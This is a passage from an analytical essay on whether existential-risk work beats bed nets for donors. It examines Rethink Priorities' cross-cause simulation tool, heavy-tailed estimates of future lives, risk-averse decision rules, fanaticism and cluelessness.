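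The side effect might also be harmful. Geruso and Spears set aside threats that become more likely when more people are alive, and a larger economy may develop dangerous technology sooner. If the side effect is harmful, e is negative, and with a large enough V the nets do more harm than good. A donor who uses an enormous V to argue for existential risk work therefore can't treat health spending as a small but certain benefit, because its unknown effect on extinction risk would matter more than the lives it saves directly.

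## Why do rare, extreme outcomes decide the average?

A future with 10^24 lives can account for most of an average even if it is very unlikely. This effect is easy to see with two or three possible futures, but much harder to see when a dozen inputs are uncertain at once. Rethink Priorities built its cross-cause tool partly to show how much remote possibilities matter in such cases.

### Inside the simulation tool

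Users of the tool choose a type of probability distribution for each input, such as the speed of space settlement, and set its bounds and a confidence interval. The tool then draws 150,000 values for every input and calculates 150,000 results, in DALYs averted per $1,000.

For an existential risk project, each run also randomly determines whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires, and the project can change the risk for a few decades at most. How long humanity lasts after that depends on the yearly risks the user sets for a series of "risk eras". By default, the tool stops counting in the year 3023, and Earth's capacity limits the population until then. If the user extends the horizon far enough, the tool assumes people settle space at a constant speed in every direction, and the user can set the density of habitable stars and the population around each one.

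Shiller, who wrote the team's introduction to the tool, received a list of default results from one user. These are some of them:

| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Small project on AI misuse | 269,000 |
| Small nuclear safety project | 48,000 |
| Small project on biological risks | 8,915 |
| Large AI misalignment project | 1,611 |
| Small project to prevent natural disasters | 1,558 |
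| Cage-free chicken campaign | 714 |
| Health charity that just meets GiveWell's standard | 21 |

The user warned that the existential risk figures change from run to run. Another user got 154 for the large AI project, which would rank it below the chicken campaign, although the team may have changed some settings in between.

In the tool's default results, preventing natural disasters does about as well as work on AI misalignment, which is odd given how low most estimates of natural extinction risk are. Shiller replied that the tool also counts disasters that kill many people without ending humanity. Over 1,000 years, these disasters account for much of the value of work on natural disasters and biological risks. The default results are therefore a poor guide to the value of preventing extinction.

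### An average that changes sign

Rethink Priorities found that existential risk projects have the highest expected value over a longer horizon, given inputs the team considers plausible. The result depends most on how long humanity lasts and how fast it settles space.

Settlement spreads outward in all directions, so, as in Tarsney's model, the number of settled stars is proportional to the cube of the speed and the cube of the time elapsed. Total life-years are the population added up over the whole period, so they grow with the fourth power of its duration. Doubling the population of each star therefore doubles total life-years, but doubling the speed multiplies them by eight, and doubling the duration multiplies them by 16.

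However, the tool couldn't estimate the resulting average reliably. With the same settings, the average could be positive in one simulation of 150,000 samples and negative in the next. It became stable only after billions of samples.

A much simpler project shows why. Suppose it nearly always yields 10 life-years but has a one-in-a-million chance of yielding a billion. Its expected value is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 life-years. The chance that the rare outcome appears at least once in 150,000 samples is

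1 − (1 − 0.000001)^150,000 ≈ 14%

In the other 86% of simulations, the average is 10, about a hundredth of the correct figure of 1,010. The average is about 6,700 if the rare outcome appears once and about 13,300 if it appears twice, so a simulation of this size can never produce an average close to the correct one.

If a quarter of the rare outcomes are backfires that destroy a billion life-years, the expected value falls to 510, but a simulation with one rare outcome gives an estimate of either about 6,700 or about −6,700. A billion samples would contain around 1,000 rare outcomes, and the typical error would shrink to about 6%.

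The real tool needs even more samples because its rare outcomes also vary enormously in size, so one draw can outweigh all the others combined. Rethink Priorities explained that the average then has the same sign as the most extreme draw. If a quarter of the effects backfire, about a quarter of the simulations should have a negative average.

One user had the opposite problem, an average that stayed too low. For a small project on biological risks, the user set the speed of settlement to 90% of the speed of light, the length of the future to 100 million years and the later risk to one in 100 million per year. The result never rose much above 1,000 DALYs per $1,000, probably because the samples included smaller disasters that the project prevented but no extinctions. When the team raised the probability of extinction, the result became very large.

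Better methods can remove much of this noise. A commenter pointed out that if a project has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting extinction, an average of only 1.5 of the tool's 150,000 samples will show it doing so. In all the others, the tool multiplies the value of the future by zero. Calculating the chance of an effect separately would be more efficient, because the tool could then use all 150,000 samples to estimate the value of the future.

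Another commenter asked why the team simulated the averages instead of calculating them directly. The team replied that simulation allows more kinds of model. Michael Dickens, a contractor who had helped build the tool, had wondered the same thing, but the team lacked the time to do direct calculation well. He later wrote code for it in his spare time, though rebuilding the tool around that code would have been a large job.

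### Where the range ends

Even a perfect calculation can only give the average of the distributions the user chose. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo supposes that the future will contain between 10^23 and 10^54 lives, with every order of magnitude in between equally likely (a *loguniform* distribution). Half of the probability lies below about 3 × 10^38 lives, but the average is 1.4 × 10^52.

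The average depends far more on the upper bound than on the lower bound. Reducing the lower bound from 10^23 lives to a single life cuts the average by less than half. Grilo mentions that the upper bound could be 10^30 times as high if a civilisation waits for the universe to cool, because computers run more efficiently at low temperatures. The average would then be about 7 × 10^81. In both cases, the average is the upper bound divided by a modest number, 71 for the original bound and 140 for the higher one.

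Rethink Priorities saw a milder version of this in ordinary projects. Some results were too rare and extreme to fit on the tool's charts but still contributed a large share of the expected value. The team concluded that the model is likely to be inaccurate if users set the bounds somewhat arbitrarily. It can also be inaccurate because it leaves out an input, which no choice of distribution can fix.

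The probabilities of extreme outcomes are just as hard to estimate. Clatterbuck says that the astronomical value of existential risk work comes from something like a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference, and that she can't tell whether the chance is really one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The first figure gives an expected value 10,000 times higher than the second.

### When inputs depend on each other

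The tool draws every input independently, so fast settlement is as likely to be paired with a short future as with a long one. In reality the two are probably related, although it isn't clear how. Settlements far apart are hard to destroy all at once, which suggests fast settlers last longer. But a civilisation able to build very fast ships can probably also build very destructive weapons.

Suppose settlement speed and duration can each be either 1 or 10, with equal probability, and total life-years are proportional to speed cubed times duration to the fourth power. If speed and duration are independent, the average is about 2.5 million. If fast settlers always last long, the average doubles to 5 million. If fast settlers always die out early, the average falls to 5,500, less than a four-hundredth of the independent figure.

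The average could even turn negative if the large AI project is more likely to backfire in futures with fast settlement, a link that Rethink Priorities warns about. Suppose there is a 10% chance of fast settlement, which makes the future worth 1,000 units instead of 1. By default, 70% of the project's effects are good, and bad effects are 30% as large as good ones. If those odds are the same in fast and slow futures, the average value of an effect is (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) × 100.9, or about 62 units. If only 10% of effects are good in the fast futures, but 70% are still good overall, the average is about −16.

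An unfavourable link has to be very strong before the project does harm on average. Because the default backfires are so mild, the share of good effects in the fast futures has to fall below about 23%. If backfires were as large as successes, the threshold would be close to 50%, which is easier to imagine. A favourable link can raise the average by much less than an unfavourable one can lower it. Even if every effect in the fast futures were good, the average would rise only from 62 to about 100.

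Without evidence for a particular link, the team suggests keeping the independent results but being slow to accept them.

A commenter noticed that the tool also samples shared assumptions, such as the probability that an animal is sentient, separately for each project. This makes it harder to tell how often one project beats another, but it doesn't affect a risk-neutral donor, because the difference between the two projects' averages stays the same.

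### Is 1,000 years too short?

Some users thought the tool's default settings left out nearly everything that mattered. In a comment on Shiller's introduction, Zach Stein-Perlman estimated that more than 10^20 times as much value would come from other sources as from biological humans. Stein-Perlman thought that humanity would gain the equivalent of 10^70 happy lives if it survived the time of perils, and that Rethink Priorities risked undervaluing long-term work by a factor of more than 10^20 if it used the tool to choose its own research.

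The gap is even larger under the default horizon. A population of ten billion accumulates 10^13 life-years over 1,000 years. If 10^70 people each live for a century, they accumulate 10^72 life-years, which is 10^59 times as many.

The team agreed that the tool underestimates the value of the far future, but pointed out that users can extend the horizon, raise the settlement speed to nearly the speed of light and assume a quintillion minds around each star. However, the tool can represent only constant or cubic population growth, and it doesn't model the end of the universe. The developer who replied guessed that the true expected value of reaching the far future is either infinite or undefined.

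Another user thought the default horizon of 1,000 years was far too short for someone who cares about the whole future, but several times too long for the common-sense case. The team had also disagreed about the default and called it a compromise. Extending the horizon would also make comparisons between causes less fair, because the tool adds later benefits only to existential risk projects. Stein-Perlman accepted that existential risk work isn't 10^20 times as good as the alternatives, mostly because work on health and animals has long-run effects too.

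### How fast does probability fall?

A future with 10^70 lives would matter much less if its probability were correspondingly small. Critics of astronomical estimates often argue that the larger an imagined future is, the less likely it is, so size and probability roughly cancel out.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejects the claim that the low probability of extreme outcomes cancels out their high value. That happens only if probability falls at least in proportion to value, which the blogger sees no reason to expect. Anyone who isn't certain that it does must also give some weight to the possibility that probability falls more slowly, and that possibility then dominates the average.

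The blogger compares this to the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays 2^N units of value after N tosses. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected value (1/2 × 2 for one toss, 1/4 × 4 for two, and so on), so the total is infinite. The philosopher Michael Huemer replies that nobody could pay the larger prizes, and that the chance of payment falls faster than the prizes grow. But if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the person can pay any prize, the total is infinite again. One commenter was unconvinced, because the expected payoff of everyday offers often falls as the promised reward grows, and the commenter saw no reason why astronomical offers should be different.

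Grilo, replying to Stein-Perlman, argued that people notice the size of a possible future but not how small its probability might be. They don't understand how 10^50 or 10^70 lives would come about, so they give both a similar probability. Under some distributions, the probabilities would be very different. For example, a *power law* with tail index α has a probability density proportional to v^−(α + 1), where v is the value of the future. If α is 1, the density at 10^70 is (10^20)^−2 = 10^−40 times the density at 10^50.

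Comparing densities understates the importance of the larger future, because density measures probability per additional life and there are far more numbers around 10^70 than around 10^50. Under the same power law, a future of at least 10^70 lives is 10^−20 times as likely as one of at least 10^50, but it is also 10^20 times as large, so every order of magnitude adds the same amount to the average. This power law has a tail index of 1, which is the dividing line in the dispute. With a higher index, the largest futures add less and less to the average, and with a lower one they dominate it.

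The table shows the average number of future lives if the total must lie between 10^10 and 10^70.

| How probability falls with size | Average number of future lives |
|---|---|
| Power law, tail index 2 | 2 × 10^10 |
| Power law, tail index 1.1 | 1.1 × 10^11 |
| Power law, tail index 1 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Power law, tail index 0.9 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Power law, tail index 0.5 | 10^40 |
| Every order of magnitude equally likely | 7 × 10^67 |

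With a tail index of 1, the average future is only 138 times as large as the smallest possible one, so the ranking of existential risk work would again depend on its chance of success and its cost. But nobody can observe the distribution of possible futures to tell whether the index is 1.1 or 0.9, and the average is about 800,000 times larger at 0.9 than at 1.1.

Bentham's Bulldog is right that the last row dominates the expected number of lives if a donor is unsure which row to believe. A donor who gives 99% credence to the first row and 1% to the last should expect 7 × 10^65 lives. The last row stops dominating only if the donor's credence in it is below roughly one in 10^57, and that much confidence about the distant future seems hard to justify.

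Grilo's other point still holds, though. He accepts that a power law may be implausible and that a loguniform distribution might be a more neutral choice. But the upper bound of a loguniform distribution largely determines its average, and there is almost no evidence for where to put that bound. He recommends caution when priorities depend on such choices. A risk-neutral donor can therefore conclude that the expected future is huge, but shouldn't attach much meaning to the exponent.

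The argument from uncertainty also applies to harm. If a donor gives 1% credence to a model in which existential risk projects do harm on average in the largest futures, that possibility gets the same enormous multiplier.

### Where does the saved probability go?

Grilo told another commenter that he still tended to think the future had an astronomical expected value, at least 10^15 lives, but doubted that anyone could easily increase it. The commenter replied that if most of the danger falls within the next few centuries, people alive now are comparatively well placed to reduce it.

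In his longer piece, Grilo argues that preventing extinction in the next few decades makes the worst futures less likely but may hardly affect the chance of the best ones. The probability removed from the worst futures could go mostly to slightly better ones, such as one in which the last person dies in 2050 instead of 2049. As an analogy, he says that if a pen is missing from his desk after ten minutes, it is probably still in his home, and the chance that it has left Europe is negligible.

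To illustrate, he supposes that the change in probability density shrinks exponentially as the value of the future, v, increases. The project's contribution at each value is then proportional to v × e^−v, which is practically zero at 1.4 × 10^52 lives, but also at 1,000 lives, where it is about 10^−431. Taken literally, the formula implies that preventing extinction would do almost nothing for the eight billion people already alive. Measuring value in a larger unit would avoid this, but which futures contribute significantly to the average would then depend on the unit chosen.

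The standard models assume that a world rescued from extinction has the same prospects as any other surviving world. If 1% of surviving worlds have an enormous future, the models assign 1% of the probability saved from extinction to such futures. As Grilo points out, modellers have guessed how near-term risk relates to the long-run future rather than measured it. A civilisation that only just escaped an engineered plague may well be more fragile than most.

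If such a close call made an enormous future ten times less likely, the value of preventing extinction would fall by roughly a factor of ten. Multiplying Grilo's median estimate of risk reduction, 2.17 basis points per $1 billion, by his average future of 1.4 × 10^52 lives gives 3 × 10^39 lives per dollar. That result would have to fall by a factor of about 10^43 to match bed nets, at $5,000 per life.

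## What happens if one is averse to risk, or cannot put a number on it?

A gap of 43 orders of magnitude matters only to a donor who ranks options by expected value. A donor who uses a different decision rule can accept every input in the models and still prefer bed nets.

Rethink Priorities illustrates risk aversion with a choice between option A, which has a 99% chance of saving 10 people, and option B, which has a 1% chance of saving 1,200. B saves 12 people on average and A saves 9.9, so a risk-neutral donor chooses B, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Many people would choose A. Duffy turned several such attitudes to risk into formulas and applied each to her twelve existential risk projects, the animal projects and bed nets.

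### Aversion to making no difference

Some donors care about the difference their own money makes, and dislike the thought that it might achieve nothing or do harm. Duffy models this attitude in two ways. In both, an existential risk project gets credit only if it prevents a catastrophe, and blame only if it causes one.

Her first model adapts *risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that the weight of an outcome in this theory depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better. Duffy lists the differences a project could make from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. If Pᵢ is the chance of getting xᵢ or better, the project is worth

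**x₁ + r(P₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + … + r(Pₙ) × (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)**

The function r converts probabilities into weights. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. For a risk-averse donor, r(p) is smaller than p, for example p^1.31. The 1% chance in option B then counts as only 0.24%, so B is worth 2.8 lives and A is still worth 9.9.

Someone with an exponent of 1.31 needs at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to prefer that gamble to saving 10 for certain. Duffy treats this as a low level of aversion, and says she chose the reasonable levels from her own intuition and a Twitter poll.

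Her second model, *weighted-linear utility*, comes from a 2023 paper by Bottomley and Williamson. It weights each outcome x by its size instead of its rank:

**sum of p × w(x) × x / sum of p × w(x)**

The weight w is smaller for large gains and larger for large losses. Suppose a project has an even chance of saving 100 lives or causing 80 deaths, and the weights are 0.8 for the gain and 1.2 for the loss. The project saves 10 lives on average, but its value under the formula is (40 − 48) / 1, or −8.

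Rethink Priorities publishes Duffy's results as logarithms. The table converts some of them into units of benefit per $1,000, so the risk-averse figures are approximate. The last two columns apply to the kind of aversion discussed next.

| Project | Risk-neutral | No-difference aversion, by rank | No-difference aversion, by size | Lower ambiguity aversion | Higher ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
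| Scenario 1 | 13 | −8 | −8 | 4 | −13 |
| Scenario 4 | 188 | 2 | 32 | 160 | 130 |
| Scenario 7 | 844 | −16 | 100 | 790 | 630 |
| Scenario 8 | 422 | −130 | −100 | 320 | 160 |
| Scenario 9 | 806 | −500 | −500 | 200 | −400 |
| Malaria nets | 19 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Cage-free campaigns, higher welfare ranges | 1,132 | 790 | 630 | 790 | 630 |
| Cage-free campaigns, lower welfare ranges | 73 | 50 | 50 | 63 | 40 |

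Every scenario in which 45% of effects are bad becomes worse than doing nothing in both models, while bed nets barely change. The five scenarios in which 90% of effects are good all stay positive when the weights depend on size. When the weights depend on rank, three stay positive, scenario 6 is roughly zero and scenario 7 is slightly negative.

Scenario 8 shows how the sign changes. The project has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 96,000 chance of causing one. With the exponent of 1.31, the first chance counts as about 1 in 500,000, while the second counts as 1 in 73,000. The harm therefore gets about seven times as much weight as the benefit, although it is less than a quarter as likely. In scenario 7 the two weights nearly cancel, so the small negative result doesn't mean much.

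For the size-based model, Duffy's results fit a weight of 1 / (1 + x^0.05) for gains and 2 minus that weight for losses of the same size. Over her 150-year horizon, preventing a catastrophe then counts at about 0.2 of its value and causing one at about 1.8, so the break-even backfire ratio is a ninth of its usual value. In scenario 8 it falls from 1.22 to 0.14, below the average backfire of 0.28. In scenario 7 it falls from 9 to 1, and the project's value remains positive.

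Assuming a larger future can make existential risk work look worse to a donor who dislikes long odds. If 10^26 life-years are at stake, roughly the 10^24 lives that Greaves and MacAskill expect, the same weights divide the break-even ratio by 41 instead of 9. Scenario 7 then has a break-even ratio of 0.22 and becomes worse than doing nothing. Rethink Priorities found something similar with moderate rank-based aversion in its companion report. When the effects of its more conservative existential risk project lasted longer, the project went from losing tens of units per $1,000 to losing thousands.

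Aversion to making no difference also affects comparisons within global health. In the companion report, a campaign for road safety laws had about a 24% chance of success and almost the same expected value as bed nets. Low to moderate levels of this aversion cut the campaign's value relative to nets by at least half.

Clatterbuck concluded from Duffy's work that projects with very large potential reductions in risk can be worthwhile despite a small chance of success and a decent chance of backfire. This is true for a risk-neutral donor, but under no-difference aversion a larger effect doesn't help much if the harm from a backfire grows with it. Scenario 12, which removes 500 to 1,000 basis points of risk per $1 billion if it succeeds, falls from 6,320 life-years per $1,000 under risk neutrality to about −3,200 in both models of no-difference aversion.

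### Aversion to uncertain changes in risk

It may seem harsh to credit a project only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, since reducing the chance of a fire is worthwhile even if the house never catches fire. Duffy's third model therefore credits a project in proportion to how much it lowers the risk.

The donor still doesn't know how large the reduction will be, or whether the risk will rise instead. *Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of relying on probabilities that are themselves uncertain. Duffy calculates the expected difference for many possible sets of inputs, then gives more weight to the worst results:

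**value = w₁ × E₁ + w₂ × E₂ + … + wₙ × Eₙ**

Here E₁ is the lowest estimate, Eₙ is the highest, and the weights fall from w₁ to wₙ and add up to 1. Suppose four equally credible estimates of a project's benefit are −1, 0, 0 and 3. Their ordinary average is 0.5. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the value is −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, slightly worse than doing nothing.

Reliable existential risk projects fare much better under this attitude. Scenario 7 keeps about three-quarters of its value at the higher level of aversion and is still about 40 times as good as bed nets. The value of Scenario 8, which is likely to have an effect but often backfires, also stays positive. Scenarios 1, 2, 9 and 12 are unlikely to have any effect and often backfire when they do, and their value turns negative at the higher level.

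Risk aversion makes an especially large difference to the comparison between scenarios 7 and 9. A risk-neutral donor rates them almost equally, but a moderately cautious donor would pay for one and refuse the other even if it were free.

### Aversion to the worst states of the world

A donor may instead care about how badly the world could go, regardless of who makes the difference. Duffy models this with Buchak's original formula, in which x₁ to xₙ are whole states of the world rather than the differences a project makes. Her states depend on whether hens and shrimp are suffering intensely and whether humanity loses its future.

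Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and a project lowers it to 9%. If survival is worth V and extinction is worth nothing, a risk-neutral donor values the project at 0.01 × V. A donor with r(p) = p² values it at

(0.91² − 0.90²) × V = 0.018 × V

The cautious donor therefore values the project 1.8 times as highly. Bed nets help people in almost every state of the world, so caution doesn't raise their value in a similar way. Caution should make existential risk work more attractive relative to bed nets, and Rethink Priorities says that it does.

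Duffy's table appears to show the opposite. Scenario 4 drops from 188 to about 25 units per $1,000, while nets stay at about 20, so its tenfold lead nearly disappears. The other existential risk scenarios also fall, by factors of roughly five to nine. Aversion to the worst states can't easily explain this, because with r(p) = p², the value of a reduction would fall to a seventh only if humanity's chance of survival were about 7%.

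This is probably because the table compares two models. The text mentions a separate "risk-neutral baseline" for the worst-state model, which may put a lower value on existential risk projects than the model behind the first column. If so, the worst-state results would show an increase over their own baseline, as the text says. The formula also supports an increase as long as extinction is fairly unlikely, but the published figures don't show how large it is for existential risk work.

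The same formula lowers the value of preventing a disaster that is already very likely. With r(p) = p², the advantage disappears when the chance of extinction exceeds 50%, because survival is then an unlikely good outcome. Rethink Priorities gives an example with this problem, suggesting that someone who wants to avoid the worst might prefer a 1% chance of saving 900 people to a 99% chance of saving 10. But if both groups will otherwise die, choosing the 900 leaves a 99% chance of the worst state, in which all 910 die. Buchak's formula favours saving the 10.

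Extinction may also not be the worst outcome. Suppose survival leads to a future worth either +1 or −1, and extinction is worth 0. A risk-neutral donor prefers survival if the good future is more likely than the bad one. For a risk-averse donor with r(p) = p², the good future must be more than 71% likely. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew used similar reasoning to argue that a risk-averse altruist might have to prefer extinction, and that even risk-neutral people might have to act cautiously out of respect for others' attitudes to risk.

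*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* disputes the last step. It argues that no known way of combining people's interests both respects their risk attitudes when the population is fixed and gives acceptable answers when the choice affects who will exist. Donors can therefore disagree about how cautious to be on behalf of future people, and an individual donor's own caution may still count against a long future.

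### Should a donor care about making the difference?

Someone who wants the world to go well has little reason to care whether their own money or somebody else's achieves it. A donor who cares about making the difference themselves may even choose a worse prospect for the world.

Suppose other people's work will save 100 lives if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Option A saves 10 more lives either way. Option B causes 90 deaths on heads and saves 111 lives on tails. The total saved is equally likely to be 110 or 10 with A, and 111 or 10 with B, so B is better for anyone who cares only about the total. Yet a donor who uses Duffy's rank-based model with an exponent of 1.31 values A at 10 and B at about −9, because B has an even chance of making that donor responsible for 90 deaths.

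When donors each avoid gambles, they can also save fewer lives as a group. For example, 10,000 donors might each choose between saving one life for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 2,000. If all of them choose the certain option, they save 10,000 people. If all of them gamble and the results are independent, they save 20,000 on average, with only about a 3% chance of saving fewer than 10,000.

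This argument is less persuasive for extinction because there is only one humanity. A thousand projects that each remove a tiny part of the risk all affect the same outcome, so funding more of them can make survival much more likely but won't make the total benefit predictable.

People who care about the difference they make themselves can reply that morality usually treats causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one. A donor who raises the risk of extinction has done something worse than a donor who did nothing. But this argument only justifies a penalty for harm and doesn't apply to projects that have no effect. If losses count 1.8 times as much and gains keep their full value, even scenario 1 stays positive, because 0.55 − 0.45 × 0.4 × 1.8 is about 0.23. The negative results in Duffy's size-based model come mainly from counting a prevented catastrophe at a fifth of its value,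 which is harder to defend on moral grounds.

Buchak's theory has also faced the older objection that anyone who departs from expected utility can be led into a series of bets that guarantees a loss, known as a *Dutch book*. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak, 2017) answers critics on this point and on the *Allais preferences*, a common pattern of choice. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No way of valuing the money makes both choices maximise expected utility, but Buchak's risk-weighted theory can allow both by giving certainty a special weight.

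The Allais preferences show that risk aversion extends beyond a few donors, but not that it should apply to saving strangers. The second $5 million usually matters less to a person than the first, whereas the thousandth person saved has as much to lose as the first. Someone can therefore consistently be risk-neutral about saving lives and still insure their own house.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

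Risk neutrality has a troubling consequence of its own, which philosophers call *fanaticism*. A large enough benefit can outweigh any modest but certain one, however small the chance of getting it. Rethink Priorities mentions the best-known example, *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger claims to have magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow for the contents of your wallet. If you think there is any chance the claim is true, the stranger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

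The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in a 2022 paper that rejecting fanaticism is even harder to justify than accepting it. One of his arguments uses a chain of small trades that starts with saving one life for certain. Most people would accept a 1% lower chance of success in exchange for saving ten times as many lives. If that trade is always reasonable, about 2,060 repetitions lead to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^2,060 lives. Anyone who thinks this final gamble is worse than saving one life for certain must reject at least one of the trades, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

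Both responses have drawbacks. Rejecting a trade means that at some point even a vast increase in the benefit can't make up for a tiny fall in its probability. If preferences don't carry over along the list, a donor can prefer each option to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last, which makes it hard to choose from the whole list.

A simple way to avoid fanaticism is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In the 18th century, the Comte de Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. By that standard, a $100 million project like Duffy's scenario 7 is worthless to a donor who counts only prevented catastrophes, because its chance of preventing one is about 1 in 13,000. But a $1 billion programme of ten such projects has a chance of about 1 in 1,300 and counts in full. So the value of the work would depend on how a funder divides the budget.

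The same problem arises with outcomes. A 1% chance of surviving into a good future can be divided into millions of more specific outcomes, each with a probability far below 1 in 10,000. A donor who ignores all of them would ignore the future altogether. People also routinely act on chances much smaller than 1 in 10,000, such as when they wear a seat belt on a short drive.

Rethink Priorities nevertheless plans to keep calculating expected values, because it thinks rounding down small probabilities usually gives the same answer. It also uses Buchak's formula and weighted-linear utility to look for options that do well under several rules. This approach is sensible for choosing its own work, but expected value and rounding down give different answers for projects near the threshold, including many in Duffy's table.

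Another proposal is to put a ceiling on value, so that additional lives matter less and less as the total approaches it. Suppose no future can count for more than 10^13 life-years. It then no longer matters whether the future holds 10^24 or 10^70 lives. A project that removes one basis point of risk per $1 billion can yield at most 1,000 life-years per $1,000. That is about 52 times as much as bed nets, if nets keep their usual value.

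But if the ceiling applies to the total value of the world, it also changes the value of nets. Saving a life in a world already close to the ceiling is worth less than saving the same life in a poorer or emptier world. The good a donor does today would then depend on how many people lived well in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant. Applying the ceiling to the difference each donor makes avoids this, but a joint programme would then be worth less than the same work done by separate donors.

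Tarsney has proposed a compromise with no fixed probability threshold. Donors may ignore small probabilities unless one option gives the world at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. If donors are very uncertain about how much value the rest of the universe contains, many gambles with a higher expected value meet this condition. Tarsney thinks this uncertainty is probably great enough to require giving priority to existential risk when it has the higher expected value, but doesn't consider the result robust. The result also depends on the value of the rest of the universe being independent of the project's value. This may be false, because a mistake about what makes a life valuable would affect both.

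The case for most existential risk work doesn't depend on extreme fanaticism. A chance of 1 in 13,000 is small for one project, but governments regulate aircraft and nuclear plants to avoid much smaller chances of disaster. The objection to fanaticism has more force against arguments like Bentham's Bulldog's, in which reducing the risk by one in 10^20 is enough because the future might contain 10^52 people.

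### When no probability is justified

All these rules require probabilities. Even Duffy's ambiguity-aversion rule starts with a precise distribution of estimates and gives extra weight to the worst ones. But for some projects, a donor may have no reason to put the chance that an effect is good at 55% rather than 45%, or to think that a backfire averages 0.4 rather than 1.5 times the size of a success.

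Greaves distinguished two kinds of *cluelessness* in 2016. In simple cases, an action might have large unforeseen effects, but we have no reason to think they are more likely to be good than bad. Helping someone across the road could change who is conceived that evening, and one of their descendants could become a tyrant or a great doctor. These possibilities are symmetrical, so a donor can reasonably treat them as cancelling out.

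In complex cases, there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, AI safety research may reduce risk but also speed up AI development. These two effects aren't symmetric, so there's no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. A precise value for q would hide how little the evidence supports it.

A donor who cannot choose a single probability can use an interval, or more generally a set of probabilities that all fit the evidence, and calculate the expected value under each. A project does good on average under all of them only if its backfire ratio always stays below break-even. The table shows q − (1 − q) × b for some invented intervals.

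| Chance that an effect is good, q | Backfire ratio, b | Lowest value of the term | Highest value of the term | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.1–0.8 | 0.10 | 0.56 | positive |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.1–1.5 | −0.25 | 0.56 | undetermined |
| 0.3–0.6 | 0.1–0.8 | −0.26 | 0.56 | undetermined |
| 0.85–0.95 | 0.1–1.5 | 0.63 | 0.95 | positive |
| 0.85–0.95 | 0.1–10 | −0.65 | 0.95 | undetermined |

With the second row, a 20% chance of any effect, and a success that removes 2 basis points of risk per $1 billion (much as in scenario 1), the project yields between −12 and 26 life-years per $1,000 over Duffy's 150 years. Bed nets, at 19.1, fall within that range. If 10^16 life-years are at stake, the range widens to between −100,000 and 224,000. A bigger future makes it matter more whether the project does good or harm, but can't resolve that uncertainty.

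There are several ways to choose between options with ranges like these. A cautious rule compares the lowest values and chooses nets. Averaging the two ends would favour the existential risk project, but it brings back the precise estimate the interval was meant to avoid. The rule of *maximality* rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. In this example, it permits both.

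Andreas Mogensen, another philosopher, applied maximality to charities in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He argued that someone who cares about the very long run might be unable to say that donating to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to a charity that grants wishes to sick children. The foundation's bed nets clearly do more good in the near term, but their long-run side effects could be much larger than that benefit.

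The earlier comparison with nets assumed that those effects were zero. Suppose instead that spending $1 billion on nets could raise or lower extinction risk by a ten-thousandth of a basis point. With 10^16 life-years at stake, that would add or subtract 100 life-years per $1,000, so the total for nets could be anywhere from −81 to 119 life-years per $1,000. Cluelessness is therefore a reason to prefer nets only if donors also have a reason to leave out the distant future.

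### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni extended this argument in a series of 2025 essays. A modeller who uses an interval for b still assumes that they know what could happen and are unsure only how likely it is. But people are unaware of many possible consequences, and aware of others only in vague terms such as "AI goes well". DiGiovanni argues that these gaps make it impossible to say, from an impartial standpoint, whether typical efforts to improve the long-run future do more good than harm in expectation.

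Asteroid deflection is a mild example. Before Sagan and Ostro's warning about misuse, a modeller would probably have set b at zero. Almost any project could have similar surprises, and the donor has to choose before finding them.

One reply is that unknown effects should cancel because they are as likely to be good as bad, but DiGiovanni objects that this treats ignorance as evidence of an exact balance. People may notice some kinds of possible consequences more easily than others, and a project's supporters have more reason to look for its benefits than its harms. The consequences they miss could therefore be good or bad on balance, although nobody can tell by how much.

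Defenders of precise probabilities say that a donor has to act anyway, and that refusing to commit to a number can lead to plainly bad choices. The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example with two bets. The first loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but someone whose probability for the event ranges from 10% to 80% may consider it permissible to refuse the first bet and then the second. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one of them.

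That is a problem for some rules for using intervals, and defenders can answer it by requiring that both bets be planned together. It also gives a donor no way to choose a precise probability. If a project's expected value changes sign between q = 0.4 and q = 0.5, choosing 0.45 makes the decision consistent but no better informed.

Another response, suggested by Greaves, is to look for actions whose long-run effects are easier to predict than those of ordinary charity. Preventing extinction is an obvious candidate because its effect would last. This helps only if the donor can also set bounds on the risk of backfiring and on how bad the future might be. Masks and ventilation, for example, probably fit the fourth row of the table, where the sign is positive throughout.

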